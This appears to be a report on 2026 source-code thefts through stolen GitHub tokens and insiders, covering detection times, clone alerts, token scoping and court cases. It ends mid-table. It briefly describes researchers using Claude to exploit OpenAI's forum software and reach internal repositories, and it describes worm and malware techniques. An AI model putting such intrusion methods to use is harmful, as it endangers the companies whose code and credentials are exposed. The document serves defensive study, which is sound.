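A month earlier, the extortion group Lapsus$ had published source code from Microsoft. Microsoft said it was already investigating the account the group had taken over, but the group's public boast made it act faster, and it cut the thieves off while they were still at work.

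In August 2022, an intruder compromised the laptop of a software engineer at LastPass, a password manager, and took 14 of about 200 repositories. LastPass detected the activity and ended it after four days, which limited how much code the intruder took. But the intruder used information from that theft in a second, more damaging attack, which reached backups of customers' encrypted passwords.

### The theft from GitHub in May 2026

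Thieves stole about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories through one employee's device. The theft began on 11 May 2026, when a criminal group called TeamPCP published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a collection of free tools for building web applications. The malicious packages stole credentials from the machines that installed them.

One victim was a developer of Nx Console, an extension with 2.2 million installs for Microsoft's code editor VS Code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GitHub Breach Traced to Malicious ‘Nx Console’ VS Code Extension*, an attacker used the developer's GitHub credentials to publish a malicious version at 12:30 UTC on 18 May. No other administrator had to approve the release, but Nx now requires approval from two administrators.

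Microsoft's marketplace offered the malicious version for only 18 minutes, but many editors install extension updates automatically. Microsoft counted 28 downloads, while Nx's figures suggested that thousands of users were affected, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (2026).

One of those users worked at GitHub. The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026) explains that the extension behaved normally but also ran a command at startup that fetched a hidden program. The program looked for GitHub tokens, AWS keys, the settings of the AI coding tool Claude Code and the contents of 1Password, a password manager.

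GitHub says in its *Investigation update* (2026) that it detected and contained the compromise of the employee's device on Monday 18 May. It isolated the device and replaced critical secrets that day and into Tuesday, starting with those that could do the most damage. GitHub found no evidence that the thieves had reached its customers' own repositories, although some internal repositories contained excerpts from customer support conversations.

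TeamPCP offered the code on a criminal forum for at least $50,000 and threatened to publish it if nobody bought it, according to The Next Web's *GitHub confirms hackers stole thousands of internal code repositories*. Tom's Hardware reported that the offer appeared before GitHub publicly confirmed the theft on 19 May, but GitHub says its staff already knew about the theft when the offer appeared.

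GitHub hasn't said whether the volume of cloning triggered the detection. It could have found the compromised laptop through the device's security software, a search for the malicious extension after Nx withdrew it, or a clone alert that led back to the employee. GitHub promised a fuller report at the end of its investigation but doesn't appear to have published one. It also hasn't confirmed how the thieves took the code. Sophos, a security company that pieced the theft together from public statements, says they cloned the repositories with stolen credentials.

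If the extension was the thieves' way in, they can't have started before 12:30 UTC on Monday 18 May. Monday ended on the American west coast at 07:00 UTC on Tuesday, so they had at most eighteen and a half hours. To take 3,800 repositories in that time, they must have copied more than three a minute on average. Even at that pace, an alert like Elastic's, which triggers at 25 clones in nine minutes, should have detected the theft if GitHub had such a rule and the thieves cloned everything through one user's account.

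The theft also created work for GitHub's customers. On 26 May, GitHub told companies that run GitHub Enterprise Server on their own machines to replace the key that verifies that updates come from GitHub. It said it was changing the key as a precaution because of the repositories the thieves had attacked. Three days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) advised organizations to check their build logs for unexpected cloning, especially by automated accounts.

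### CrowdSec's four months

CrowdSec, a French security company, lost about 170 private repositories four days after the theft from GitHub and didn't find out until September. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy* (2026) gives the sequence:

- On 11 May TeamPCP's malicious TanStack packages appeared. CrowdSec says the attack compromised the laptop of an employee who was about to leave, but hasn't said on what day.
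- On 22 May somebody used an OAuth token from his GitHub account to copy the repositories. He had just left, but CrowdSec had kept this account open so that he could finish some work.
- On 25 May CrowdSec removed the account, without knowing about the theft.
- On 17 August somebody tried to use an AWS credential from the stolen code, but got no further.
- On 16 September the code appeared on an online forum and CrowdSec learned of the leak, 117 days after the copying.

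CrowdSec found no trace of the token in the GitHub logs it could check, so GitHub's support staff had to trace the token's history. GitHub keeps clone records for only seven days, which may explain why. If so, the record still existed on the day CrowdSec closed the account. Checking what the account had cloned in the past week, which a company can do every time somebody leaves, might then have revealed the theft within three days.

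In its first public statement, on 17 September, CrowdSec (2026) said that no names or client data had leaked. A day later it reported that the code contained the email addresses of 83 users and personal details of 51 potential investors. CrowdSec also argued that the leaked code could do it little harm, because its service depends on the large number of users who report attacks. That argument would not apply to the training code of a company that sells access to an AI model.

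### OpenAI, Meta and Red Hat

In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron AI had used Claude to get into an OpenAI repository. The newspaper's sources said the repository contained the company's "algorithmic secrets". According to Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, OpenAI's user forum ran on software with a known flaw in how it handled images, and Claude helped the researchers exploit it. They then found a fault in OpenAI's employee sign-in system, took over an employee's account and reached the company's internal GitHub environment.

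The researchers reported the problem about three hours after breaking into the forum, and OpenAI fixed it within 14 hours of their report. There is no sign that OpenAI noticed the intrusion before then. But three hours is a short time to detect an intrusion, and people who want to demonstrate a flaw don't need to copy every repository. Deutscher dates these events to 24 June and to the release of Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic released that model on 24 July, so the month is probably a mistake.

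In May, the TanStack attack had already compromised two OpenAI employees' devices and given the attackers access to what The Hacker News calls "a limited set" of the company's internal repositories.

In October 2026, Meta disclosed that hackers had used stolen credentials to take source code from its GitHub repositories, along with the personal data of 1,500 people, most of them Meta employees in the United States (Kovacs, 2026, *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach*). It isn't clear how many repositories the thieves copied or how long they had access. Meta keeps most of its code in its own monorepo, which delivers code one file at a time, so the GitHub theft probably doesn't show how well that design protects code.

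The largest number of repositories comes from an earlier case, in which a group calling itself Crimson Collective claimed in October 2025 to have copied about 28,000 repositories from a GitLab server that Red Hat's consultants used for customer projects. Red Hat confirmed that an intruder had copied data from the server, and said it had detected the access and shut the intruder out. It didn't say which credential the intruder used or when the copying began. The server ran GitLab's free edition, which lacks the streamed clone records and the download limit that GitLab sells in its top tier.

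### How long each theft went unnoticed

| Theft | Credential | Repositories taken | First copy to discovery | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroku, April 2022 | OAuth tokens for a connected application | Some of Heroku's own; total across victims undisclosed | 3 days | The code host, after the thief used a stolen AWS key |
| LastPass, August 2022 | A software engineer's compromised laptop | 14 of about 200 | Up to 4 days | The company's own detection |
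| Red Hat, 2025 | Undisclosed | About 28,000, by the thieves' count | Undisclosed | Red Hat says it detected the access; the thieves then announced the theft |
| GitHub, May 2026 | Credentials from an employee's device | About 3,800 | Under 19 hours | The company's own detection; trigger undisclosed |
| Grafana Labs, May 2026 | A leaked credential from an automated build | All | 43 hours | A ransom demand |
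| CrowdSec, May 2026 | A former employee's OAuth token | About 170 | 117 days | The code appeared on a forum |
| OpenAI, reported September 2026 | An employee's account, through a sign-in fault | Unclear | Same day | The researchers' own report |
| Meta, disclosed October 2026 | Stolen credentials | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Detection times depended heavily on what the thief wanted. Grafana's thief wanted money, so the company heard from them within two days. Whoever took CrowdSec's code had no reason to get in touch, and the theft went unnoticed for almost four months. A competitor or government that steals AI training code wouldn't ask for a ransom or offer the code on a forum. CrowdSec is probably the best comparison for that kind of theft, because the thief kept quiet and nothing in the company's own records revealed the theft.

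The table also can't include thefts that nobody has discovered yet, so typical discovery times are probably longer than these.

### Private repositories made public

Some malware exposes code without any suspicious cloning from the thief's account. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of the Nx build tools, from the same project that makes Nx Console, and stole developers' GitHub tokens. They then used the tokens to make thousands of private repositories public, so anyone could download the code without signing in.

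A clone alert is nearly useless when an attacker uses a stolen token to make a private repository public, because the attacker copies nothing with the token and strangers download the code anonymously. Elastic's token rule and Google's rule both ignore clones of public repositories, so they wouldn't fire even if those downloads were logged.

The Shai-Hulud worm, which spread from one developer's packages to the next in September 2025, made public copies of a company's private repositories under the affected developer's own account and added "-migration" to their names. The worm had to read each repository to copy it, so the company's log might show that step. But the company's rules and logs didn't cover the public copy, because it was outside the company's GitHub organization.

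Jacobs reports in *Hackers breach GitHub and access 3,800 internal repositories now listed for sale* that TeamPCP's version, Mini Shai-Hulud, creates GitHub repositories to store the encrypted credentials it has stolen. The repositories all carry the phrase "A Mini Shai-Hulud Has Appeared", so investigators can find them by searching for it.

Simple measures work better than clone alerts against this type of exposure. A company can forbid ordinary members from changing a repository's visibility and raise an alert whenever anyone changes it. Such changes are rare, so the alert should produce few false alarms. To find public copies elsewhere, the company has to search GitHub for the names of its repositories or for distinctive lines of its code.

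### Why an alert often comes too late

A thief who copies r repositories a minute for t minutes before the company cuts off access gets r × t repositories, or all N that the credential can read if N is smaller. Suppose a script at the imaginary company clones 30 repositories a minute in random order, using a credential that can read all 4,000.

| Time until the company cuts off access | Repositories taken | Training repositories among them, on average |
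|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 150 | 2 |
| 30 minutes | 900 | 14 |
| 2 hours | 3,600 | 54 |
| 43 hours, as at Grafana | 4,000 | 60 |

Even if a security team takes only half an hour to read an alert, call the engineer and cancel the token, the thief still gets almost a quarter of everything. A thief who searched for training code first would already have all 60 repositories.

A cap doesn't depend on t. In the real cases, a limit of 30 repositories would have left the thieves with less than 1% of the GitHub repositories they took and about 18% of those they took from CrowdSec, provided they had only one account to copy with.

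Thieves may have several stolen tokens. A campaign that the security company Wiz calls Gheist used tokens from more than 850 compromised GitHub accounts. In some large organizations, it went through the tokens of several users and automated accounts within minutes and cloned private repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026). If a thief divides 60 clones evenly among eight tokens, no token is used for more than eight clones, which is below many thresholds and any reasonable cap. Counting clones across the whole company by network address or client program would help. Gheist's software sent the name "gheist" with its requests, so victims could search their logs for it.

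Restricting employees' access reduces the number of repositories that stolen credentials expose. Thieves got 3,800 repositories from GitHub through one compromised device, while two compromised devices at OpenAI gave access to only a "limited set". Tighter permissions at OpenAI could explain the difference. The press had reported the year before that OpenAI restricted access to sensitive algorithms, but neither company has published how many repositories the affected employees could read. At LastPass, the intruder took only 14 of about 200 repositories, and it's also unclear whether permissions prevented the intruder from taking more or the intruder chose not to.

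A late alert can still prevent further damage if the company replaces the passwords and keys in the stolen code before somebody uses them. The time available varies widely. In one organization that Gheist attacked, somebody was using its cloud credentials within hours, although Wiz doesn't say how that person got them. At CrowdSec, 87 days passed between the copying and the attempt to use the AWS credential. Even an alert a month after the copying would have given CrowdSec almost two months to replace that credential, though it wouldn't have recovered any code.

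### Shorter lifetimes and narrower scopes

Many people blame thefts like these on long-lived credentials. Nathaniel Quist of the security company Palo Alto Networks called these credentials the biggest factor in TeamPCP's success, Jacobs reports. Such credentials are common. *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* (Arghire, 2026) describes more than half a million still-working credentials in public repositories. About 200,000 of them appeared after GitHub began blocking such uploads by default.

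Tokens that expired after eight hours would probably have stopped two of the thefts in the table. Grafana's credential leaked on 11 May, and the thief started cloning with it on 14 May. If the malicious package reached the CrowdSec employee's laptop soon after its release, the thief waited about eleven days before using the stolen token.

The same limit might not have helped GitHub, where the thieves had everything within hours of stealing the credentials. If thieves steal an eight-hour token at a random moment, it has four hours left on average, which is long enough to copy all 4,000 of the imaginary company's repositories at 30 a minute. A one-hour token would have half an hour left on average, enough to copy 900. Shorter lifetimes mainly protect against thieves who wait before using the credentials they collect, and automation is making such delays rarer. When Mini Shai-Hulud stole a token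 that could publish packages, it immediately released malicious versions of them, according to Lupin & Holmes' *TanStack Compromised* (2026).

Thieves can also steal a short-lived token at the moment a program needs it. TanStack had replaced its long-lived publishing tokens with temporary ones and required a second login step for all its package maintainers. Endor Labs describes TanStack as a target that "did everything right on paper". The attacker ran code on TanStack's build machine and took the temporary token from its memory, according to an advisory that GitLab publishes. Similarly, if a program on an engineer's laptop renews the token automatically, it must keep a longer-lasting secret, which malware can steal instead.

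Narrowing what a token can read is more reliable than shortening its life, because a thief can't get around a narrow scope by working fast. A build job that compiles one program could have a token for only the three repositories it needs, and a thief who stole it could clone only those three. Narrow tokens suit machines better than people. An engineer who works across 40 repositories needs a token that covers all 40 or has to keep creating new ones, and many will choose the widest scope available to avoid the trouble.

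CrowdSec had kept the former employee's account open for some unfinished work, which is unlikely to have required access to all 170 private repositories. Limiting the account to the few he was working on would have been even simpler, and would have taken an administrator a few minutes.

### Restricting where a token works

Accepting credentials only from approved network addresses or devices might have prevented most of the GitHub theft. The malicious extension sent the credentials it found to the thieves, which suggests that they copied the code from their own machines. But GitHub hasn't said where the requests came from, and a program running on the employee's laptop could have cloned the code from an approved device.

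To work at CrowdSec, an address rule would have had to cover OAuth tokens as well as passwords and SSH keys. It would also have had to block the former employee's home connection, or at least require him to finish his work over the company's network.

Build systems are the hardest case. Gheist planted a workflow, a set of instructions for GitHub's automated build service, in each repository a stolen token could reach. An address rule might block the request that plants the workflow, but once planted, it runs on machines the company already trusts. It then prints the repository's secrets into a log, slightly disguised so that GitHub's filter doesn't hide them. GitHub holds suspicious workflows in public repositories until a person approves them, but Wiz found that this protection didn't cover private repositories or GitHub Enterprise Server, so a company would have to add its own approval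 step there.

### Cancelling stolen tokens

An alert is only useful if the company then cancels the right credentials, and several companies that knew about a compromise failed to do so. Grafana detected the TanStack attack on the day it happened, but it wrongly judged one build workflow to be unaffected and so missed the token that the thief later used.

Similar oversights occurred throughout 2026. In *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, Fadilpašić (2026) attributes the breach to somebody forgetting to change compromised credentials. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that nobody had cancelled a leaked master key for LiteLLM, software for connecting to AI models, and that attackers used the key to help steal GitHub tokens.

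Even when a company knows which keys have leaked, replacing them can take days. A contractor for CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, left dozens of the agency's credentials in a public repository for almost six months. After a journalist alerted the agency, it took more than 48 hours to cancel the AWS keys and many of the other secrets (Krebs, 2026, *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak*). CISA blamed the complexity of its systems and their connections to outside partners. A company can cancel tokens faster if it keeps a list of the systems that depend on each one, because it knows what will stop working.

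Attackers have also begun to retaliate when companies cancel tokens. Semgrep's *TanStack Router Packages Hit by Mini Shai-Hulud TheBeautifulSandsOfTime Supply Chain Attack* reports that the malware may install a program that repeatedly tests whether a stolen token still works, and that may destroy data on the token owner's computer once the token stops working. To avoid this, a company can switch off the computer before cancelling the token. This takes a few minutes if the company knows which computer is infected, and the thief can keep copying during that time.

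Cancelling a stolen token doesn't always shut attackers out. In November 2026, attackers used about 4,800 compromised GitHub accounts to look for projects they could alter, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026), a Russian account of the same campaign, explains that their script could create new AWS keys and add its own credentials to a company's applications on Microsoft's cloud, so the attackers kept access after the company changed its passwords. They also removed their changes quickly. In one repository, the malicious file appeared at 14:01 and was gone by 14:05, so anyone who looked later would have seen nothing wrong.

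## Did monitoring catch employees who took code?

Employees who take code usually use their own credentials, on company laptops, to open files they have permission to read. Short-lived tokens and address restrictions might have stopped several of the outsiders, but they don't hinder these employees. The company has to rely on its records of what employees read and what they send out of its network. Trials and lawsuits have produced detailed accounts of how useful those records were.

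In the public cases, no company clearly caught an employee through an alert on reading or cloning code. Suspicion came from something else, such as a tip or an outgoing transfer, and investigators then used the logs to find out what the employee had taken.

### Goldman Sachs and Waymo

Sergey Aleynikov wrote software for Goldman Sachs's high-speed trading system, so he had permission to read its code. On his last day, in June 2009, he uploaded more than 500,000 lines of it to a server in Germany and deleted his command history. Within weeks, Goldman found the transfer in its records of outgoing traffic. The FBI arrested him on 3 July, 28 days after the upload.

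Aleynikov admitted copying files but said he had wanted only the open-source parts. A jury convicted him in 2010, and a judge sentenced him to just over eight years in prison. In 2012 an appeals court overturned the conviction because the federal laws used to charge him didn't cover code that a bank kept for its own use. Congress widened the trade secret law later that year. New York State then prosecuted him under its own law, and its highest court upheld a conviction on one count in 2018.

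Anthony Levandowski was a senior engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. According to Waymo, he downloaded about 14,000 files in December 2015 from an internal version control server that he was allowed to use. Most were hardware designs. He resigned six weeks later and founded a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought in 2016.

Waymo said its suspicions grew in December 2016, when a supplier mistakenly emailed it a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked like one of Waymo's own. Investigators reconstructed the downloads from the server's logs and from traces on Levandowski's laptop, which he had wiped. Waymo sued Uber 14 months after the downloads, and the companies settled in 2018. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a single document that tracked the project's progress. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned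 him in January 2021.

### Linwei Ding's uploads

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres, where it trains AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job gave him permission to read confidential information about the data centres' hardware, the software that managed it and the AI models it ran.

Ding took mainly design documents and specifications, so a code host's clone records would probably have captured little of his copying. But the documents covered much of what an engineer would need to know to build an AI training system. They described Google's own AI chips (TPUs) and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

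He uploaded the first 129 files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and had uploaded nearly 600 within about two months, according to The Wire China, a news magazine. The uploads continued until 2 May 2023. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* puts the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. In June 2022 a Beijing start-up offered him a job as its chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing AI supercomputers.

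Google recorded these uploads as they happened but didn't recognise them as theft. Its security staff said at the trial that one monitoring system captured about three trillion data points a day and another recorded six million uploads and downloads a day. Ding's first 129 files would have been about one in every 46,500 transfers on a typical day.

Ding's files were also harder to recognise than ordinary copies because he had put the material into his own notes, which lacked the identifying details that Google's software looked for. Google was also running its baseline detector, Facade, during these years, but according to the Facade paper, it can't catch employees who steal files related to their own work.

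### How Google found out

Google did notice a later and much smaller upload. The indictment and The Wire China's account of the trial give the sequence:

- On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded 66 files to a second personal account while he was in China. Google noticed, and was concerned because some of the files contained information about its employees, which he could have used to recruit them.
- On 8 December a Google investigator called him. Ding said he wasn't leaving and signed a statement that he had deleted every confidential file he held. The investigator closed the case.
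- On 14 December Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.
- On 26 December he resigned.
- On the night of 28 December somebody outside Google told the company that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access, searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads.
- On 6 January the FBI searched his home, a day before his flight.

Google therefore discovered the main theft 19 months after it began, and only because of the tip. It had a chance to find the theft three weeks earlier, after the alarm on outgoing transfers, but the investigator relied on a written promise from Ding instead of searching Ding's full history. Google's logs on 8 December already included the uploads from 2022 and 2023, so a search that day could have found more than a thousand confidential files.

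Google missed two other signs. The indictment describes an alert that compares where an employee's badge is scanned with the location of their network address. Ding's intern scanned Ding's badge at the California office on 4, 6 and 8 December while Ding was in China. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch, and investigators discovered the scans only after the tip, when they watched security camera footage. On 28 December, Google's systems refused Ding access to several internal documents and logged the refusals, but that didn't start the investigation either.

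### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. His lawyers had said the notes were for his own career and pointed out that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the material.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Ding had taken enough to rebuild anything. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), prosecutors said the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process". A defence expert, Steve Novak, thought it very implausible that anyone could replicate even parts of the system from the 105 documents at issue. The documents may have fallen well short of a working copy of the system but could still have saved a competitor years of work.

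Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August 2026 because there was insufficient evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, but he left the theft convictions in place. In an earlier order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

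On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports a $25,000 fine, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500.

The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage convictions, according to ETV Bharat's *Beijing Blasts US Sanctions On 5 Chinese Firms Tied To Ex-Google Engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies.

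### xAI's claims against its former engineers

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, on 28 August 2025. Its *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, stealing trade secrets, breaking California's law on computer data access, and fraud. No court appears to have decided whether Li took the code.

According to xAI, Li copied trade secrets onto his own devices on 25 July 2025, the day he received the second of two payments for company stock. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August during a routine review of logs from its security software, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*.

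If xAI's account is accurate, it found the theft through its own logs, without a tip, 17 days after the copying and two weeks after Li resigned. That was far quicker than Google's discovery of Ding's main theft, but it still left plenty of time to copy the files again or read the important parts.

xAI also says that Li confessed. PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology* quotes the complaint's claim that he admitted the theft in a handwritten document during meetings in mid-August. A written admission would be strong evidence, but the public description of it comes from the company suing him.

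In a separate lawsuit, xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging xAI employees to bring secrets with them. According to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's summary, *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, xAI alleged that Li had uploaded all the source code for its AI model Grok to personal accounts and later opened those accounts from OpenAI's network. It also alleged that another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied code for xAI's infrastructure and for the machines that run its finished models, and that a finance executive had taken plans for new data centres.

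OpenAI argued in its *Motion to Dismiss* that xAI hadn't alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, used or knew about the secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI revise its complaint. She wrote that there was "no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged" the engineers to copy code, according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*.

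Lin dismissed the revised suit on 15 June 2026 and didn't let xAI try again. She reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

Neither ruling decides whether the engineers did what xAI alleges. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a suit at this stage generally assumes the factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. Lin's February order describes Li and Fraiture as having transferred xAI's code to their own devices, but that isn't a finding that they did.

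### What first exposed each theft

| Person | What they could read | How long the copying lasted | What first raised suspicion | What the logs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleynikov, Goldman Sachs | The trading code he worked on | Mainly his last day | Records of outgoing traffic | The time and destination of the upload |
| Levandowski, Waymo | His project's design server | Days | His work for a competitor, then a misdirected email | About 14,000 downloads |
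| Ding, Google | Documents related to his job | Almost a year | A tip from outside | More than 1,000 uploads, with dates |
| Li, xAI (alleged) | Apparently all of Grok's source code | One day | A routine review of security logs | The copying itself |

None of these four thefts was discovered through an alert about what an employee read. One was discovered through records of outgoing traffic, one through a tip, and one after an employee left and an email was misdirected. xAI says it discovered the fourth by reviewing logs. Those logs probably recorded copying to Li's devices, which he allegedly did on 25 July, but they could also have recorded what he read. Searches of devices and accounts confirmed thefts that companies already suspected. Yandex learned about a former employee's leak when its code appeared in public.

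It is unclear what alerted the companies in two other recent cases. Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a research company near Los Angeles, transferred more than 3,600 files that included missile-detection technology. He received 46 months in prison after pleading guilty, according to the US Department of Justice. In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), a dispute between two suppliers of equipment for chip factories, an appeals court wrote that Comet "quickly discovered" the theft of thousands of its files, and ordered a new trial.

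The most likely exception is TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which said in August 2025 that it had discovered possible trade secret leaks through routine monitoring. The company didn't say whether the monitoring had detected unusual reading or copying.

### Checking what people took before they left

In all four cases in the table, the company learned of the main theft only after the employee had resigned or left. A company could therefore check the logs of everyone who leaves, without waiting for an alert. How far back it needs to look varies widely.

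| Person | Time between the copying and the departure | Would a 90-day check cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aleynikov | None, because he copied on his last day | Yes, if the company checks after that day |
| Li (alleged) | 3 days before he resigned | Yes |
| Levandowski | About six weeks before he resigned | Yes |
| Ding | Between 238 and 584 days before he resigned, for the main uploads | No |

Even in Ding's case, a 90-day check would have found the 66 files from December and given Google a second reason to search further back. If 300 engineers leave the imaginary company each year and each check takes two hours, the checks take 600 hours a year, less than a third of one analyst's working time.

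These checks work better on outgoing transfers than on repository telemetry. If Ana resigns from the training team and an analyst sees only that she made hundreds of fetches from repositories she worked on, the analyst has little to ask her about.

Other defences would have helped in some of these cases. A download of 14,000 files would exceed almost any file-count threshold, although an honest engineer's first copy from a central server might also contain thousands. Decoys would be useful against someone who took all of Grok's code, as Li allegedly did, but Ding selected documents related to his job and would probably have avoided the decoys.

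Ding's uploads included 4,374 screenshots. If Google had kept the documents on remote machines and blocked screen captures and transfers, he would have needed another way to copy them, such as photographing his screen. At ten seconds a picture, that many photographs would take about 12 hours. A determined thief could still do that over a year, but it would be more tedious than taking screenshots, and a colleague might notice.

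The effect of tighter access limits is less clear. According to the indictment, Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose jobs related to them. Ding's lawyers said more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents. Both claims could be true if they refer to different documents. Either way, tighter limits would probably have left Ding with access to the material he needed for his own work.

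### Why public cases are a poor sample

These cases became public because someone discovered the theft and then sued or prosecuted. They can't show how many employees took code undetected, or how many were stopped by companies that never disclosed it.

At first, Google detected an upload by Ding, contacted him, got a signed statement and closed the case. Without the tip three weeks later, the case might never have become public. If companies handle most alerts this way, successful alerts will rarely appear in court records.

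Suppose 100 employees take code from their companies. Alerts on repository reads catch 40 of them, tips expose another 10 after they join competitors, and nobody discovers the other 50. The companies deal privately with 38 of the 40 because those employees haven't yet given the code to anyone, but they sue 8 of the 10 who joined competitors. The public record then contains ten cases, only two of which came from alerts. Somebody reading those cases would conclude that alerts expose one in five discovered thefts, when they actually exposed four in five.

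The numbers are invented, and the real bias could be smaller. The bias could also hide failures, since companies have good reasons not to publicise a theft that their monitoring missed. A careful thief who takes a few files and never starts a rival company is the least likely to appear in public records.

Prosecutors are also selective. Law360's *When Trade Secret Litigation And Criminal Law Collide* (2025) says the high burden of proof probably deters many criminal prosecutions, and that prosecutors are most likely to pursue cases with foreign actors or massive harm. Ding's case involved a Chinese start-up, advanced AI technology and a defendant about to leave the country. An engineer who takes a data loader to another American company is much less likely to face a criminal trial, even if that kind of theft is common.

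We can't calculate any detector's recall from the public cases. In one well-documented case, Google restricted access to some documents, logged transfers and employed people to investigate alerts, but missed over a thousand uploads for more than a year. A smaller company using the same monitoring products might have missed them too.

### Logs as proof in court

Logs can also provide evidence for a lawsuit, even if the company detects the theft late. A company that sues a former employee has to establish what the person took and when, and by then the employee may have deleted the files or wiped the laptop. Ding deleted thousands of files from his work laptop the morning after the tip, but Google's logs recorded the deletions and the earlier uploads.

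Prosecutors used the upload dates as evidence of motive. They told the jury that Ding's copying matched his activities in China, and that he uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for technical details. The logs also contradicted the statement he had signed on 8 December. He had uploaded the files to an account he still controlled, and the FBI later found more than 1,000 of them there.

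The same dates helped Ding's defence against the espionage charges. He had finished the main uploads by 2 May 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. Judge Chhabria said it was hard to conclude that Ding "had that intent in April based on what he did in September or October", according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors also pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, but Chhabria doubted that moving files he had already stolen could count as another theft.

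If Google had kept its logs for only 180 days, a search on 29 December 2023 would have found none of the main uploads, the last of which was in May. A one-year log would have missed the earliest uploads, nearly 600 documents, including 55 that the government said were trade secrets. A company that expects to discover thefts as slowly as Google did needs to keep its logs for about two years.

A company's logs are much less useful for proving what happened to the code after it left. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* argues that it may be impossible to tell whether stolen source code contributed to a rival's AI model without deep access to that rival's systems and development history. In xAI's suit against OpenAI, xAI's lawyers similarly said they couldn't get evidence that OpenAI had encouraged the copying until the court let them demand OpenAI's documents.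 The judge dismissed the suit before that stage.

### Logs and "reasonable measures"

American law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a defendant can argue that the company's measures were inadequate. Logging can help rebut that argument. The indictment against Ding lists transfer logs and automated risk analysis among Google's safeguards, along with guards, badge-controlled floors, confidentiality agreements and staff training.

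Besides the 160,000 employees with access, Ding's lawyers pointed to other weaknesses in those safeguards, including documents with no confidentiality notice and a labelling system that nobody seemed to understand. They also said some of the information was already public in patents.

The jury convicted Ding on every count, but it found that prosecutors had failed to prove 97 of 112 alleged trade secrets, according to his request for a new trial, quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026). The figures don't show whether those 97 failed because Google had protected them poorly or for some other reason, such as being public already.

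Segmenting repositories can therefore also strengthen a company's legal position. If the imaginary company labels its 60 training repositories, limits access to 150 engineers and logs every read, its lawyers can show a court who had access and why. If all 2,000 engineers can read the code, the log would also help the defence, because it would show how many people outside the training team had opened the code.

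Courts can find a company's safeguards reasonable even if they don't catch the thief. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official, told The Wire China that Google's handling of insider threats had been "horrific". The jury still convicted Ding, so it must have found that Google's measures were reasonable for at least some of the documents he took.

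## Can slow accumulation be told from ordinary work?

Linwei Ding copied Google's documents for almost a year, and no alert about his reading exposed him. An employee who copies source code slowly could also go unnoticed, because no single day's copying looks unusual. To catch this, a company can add up what each engineer reads over weeks or months. How well that works depends mostly on how much of the stolen system the thief already reads for work.

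Suppose an engineer at the imaginary company opens a repository they have never read before about once a week (0.2 per working day). Over 60 working days that comes to 12. A thief wants all 60 training repositories, has permission to read them, and takes at most one a day on top of ordinary work.

| Case | Thief | Training repositories already read for work | Still to collect | Expected new repositories in 60 days |
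|---|---|---|---|---|
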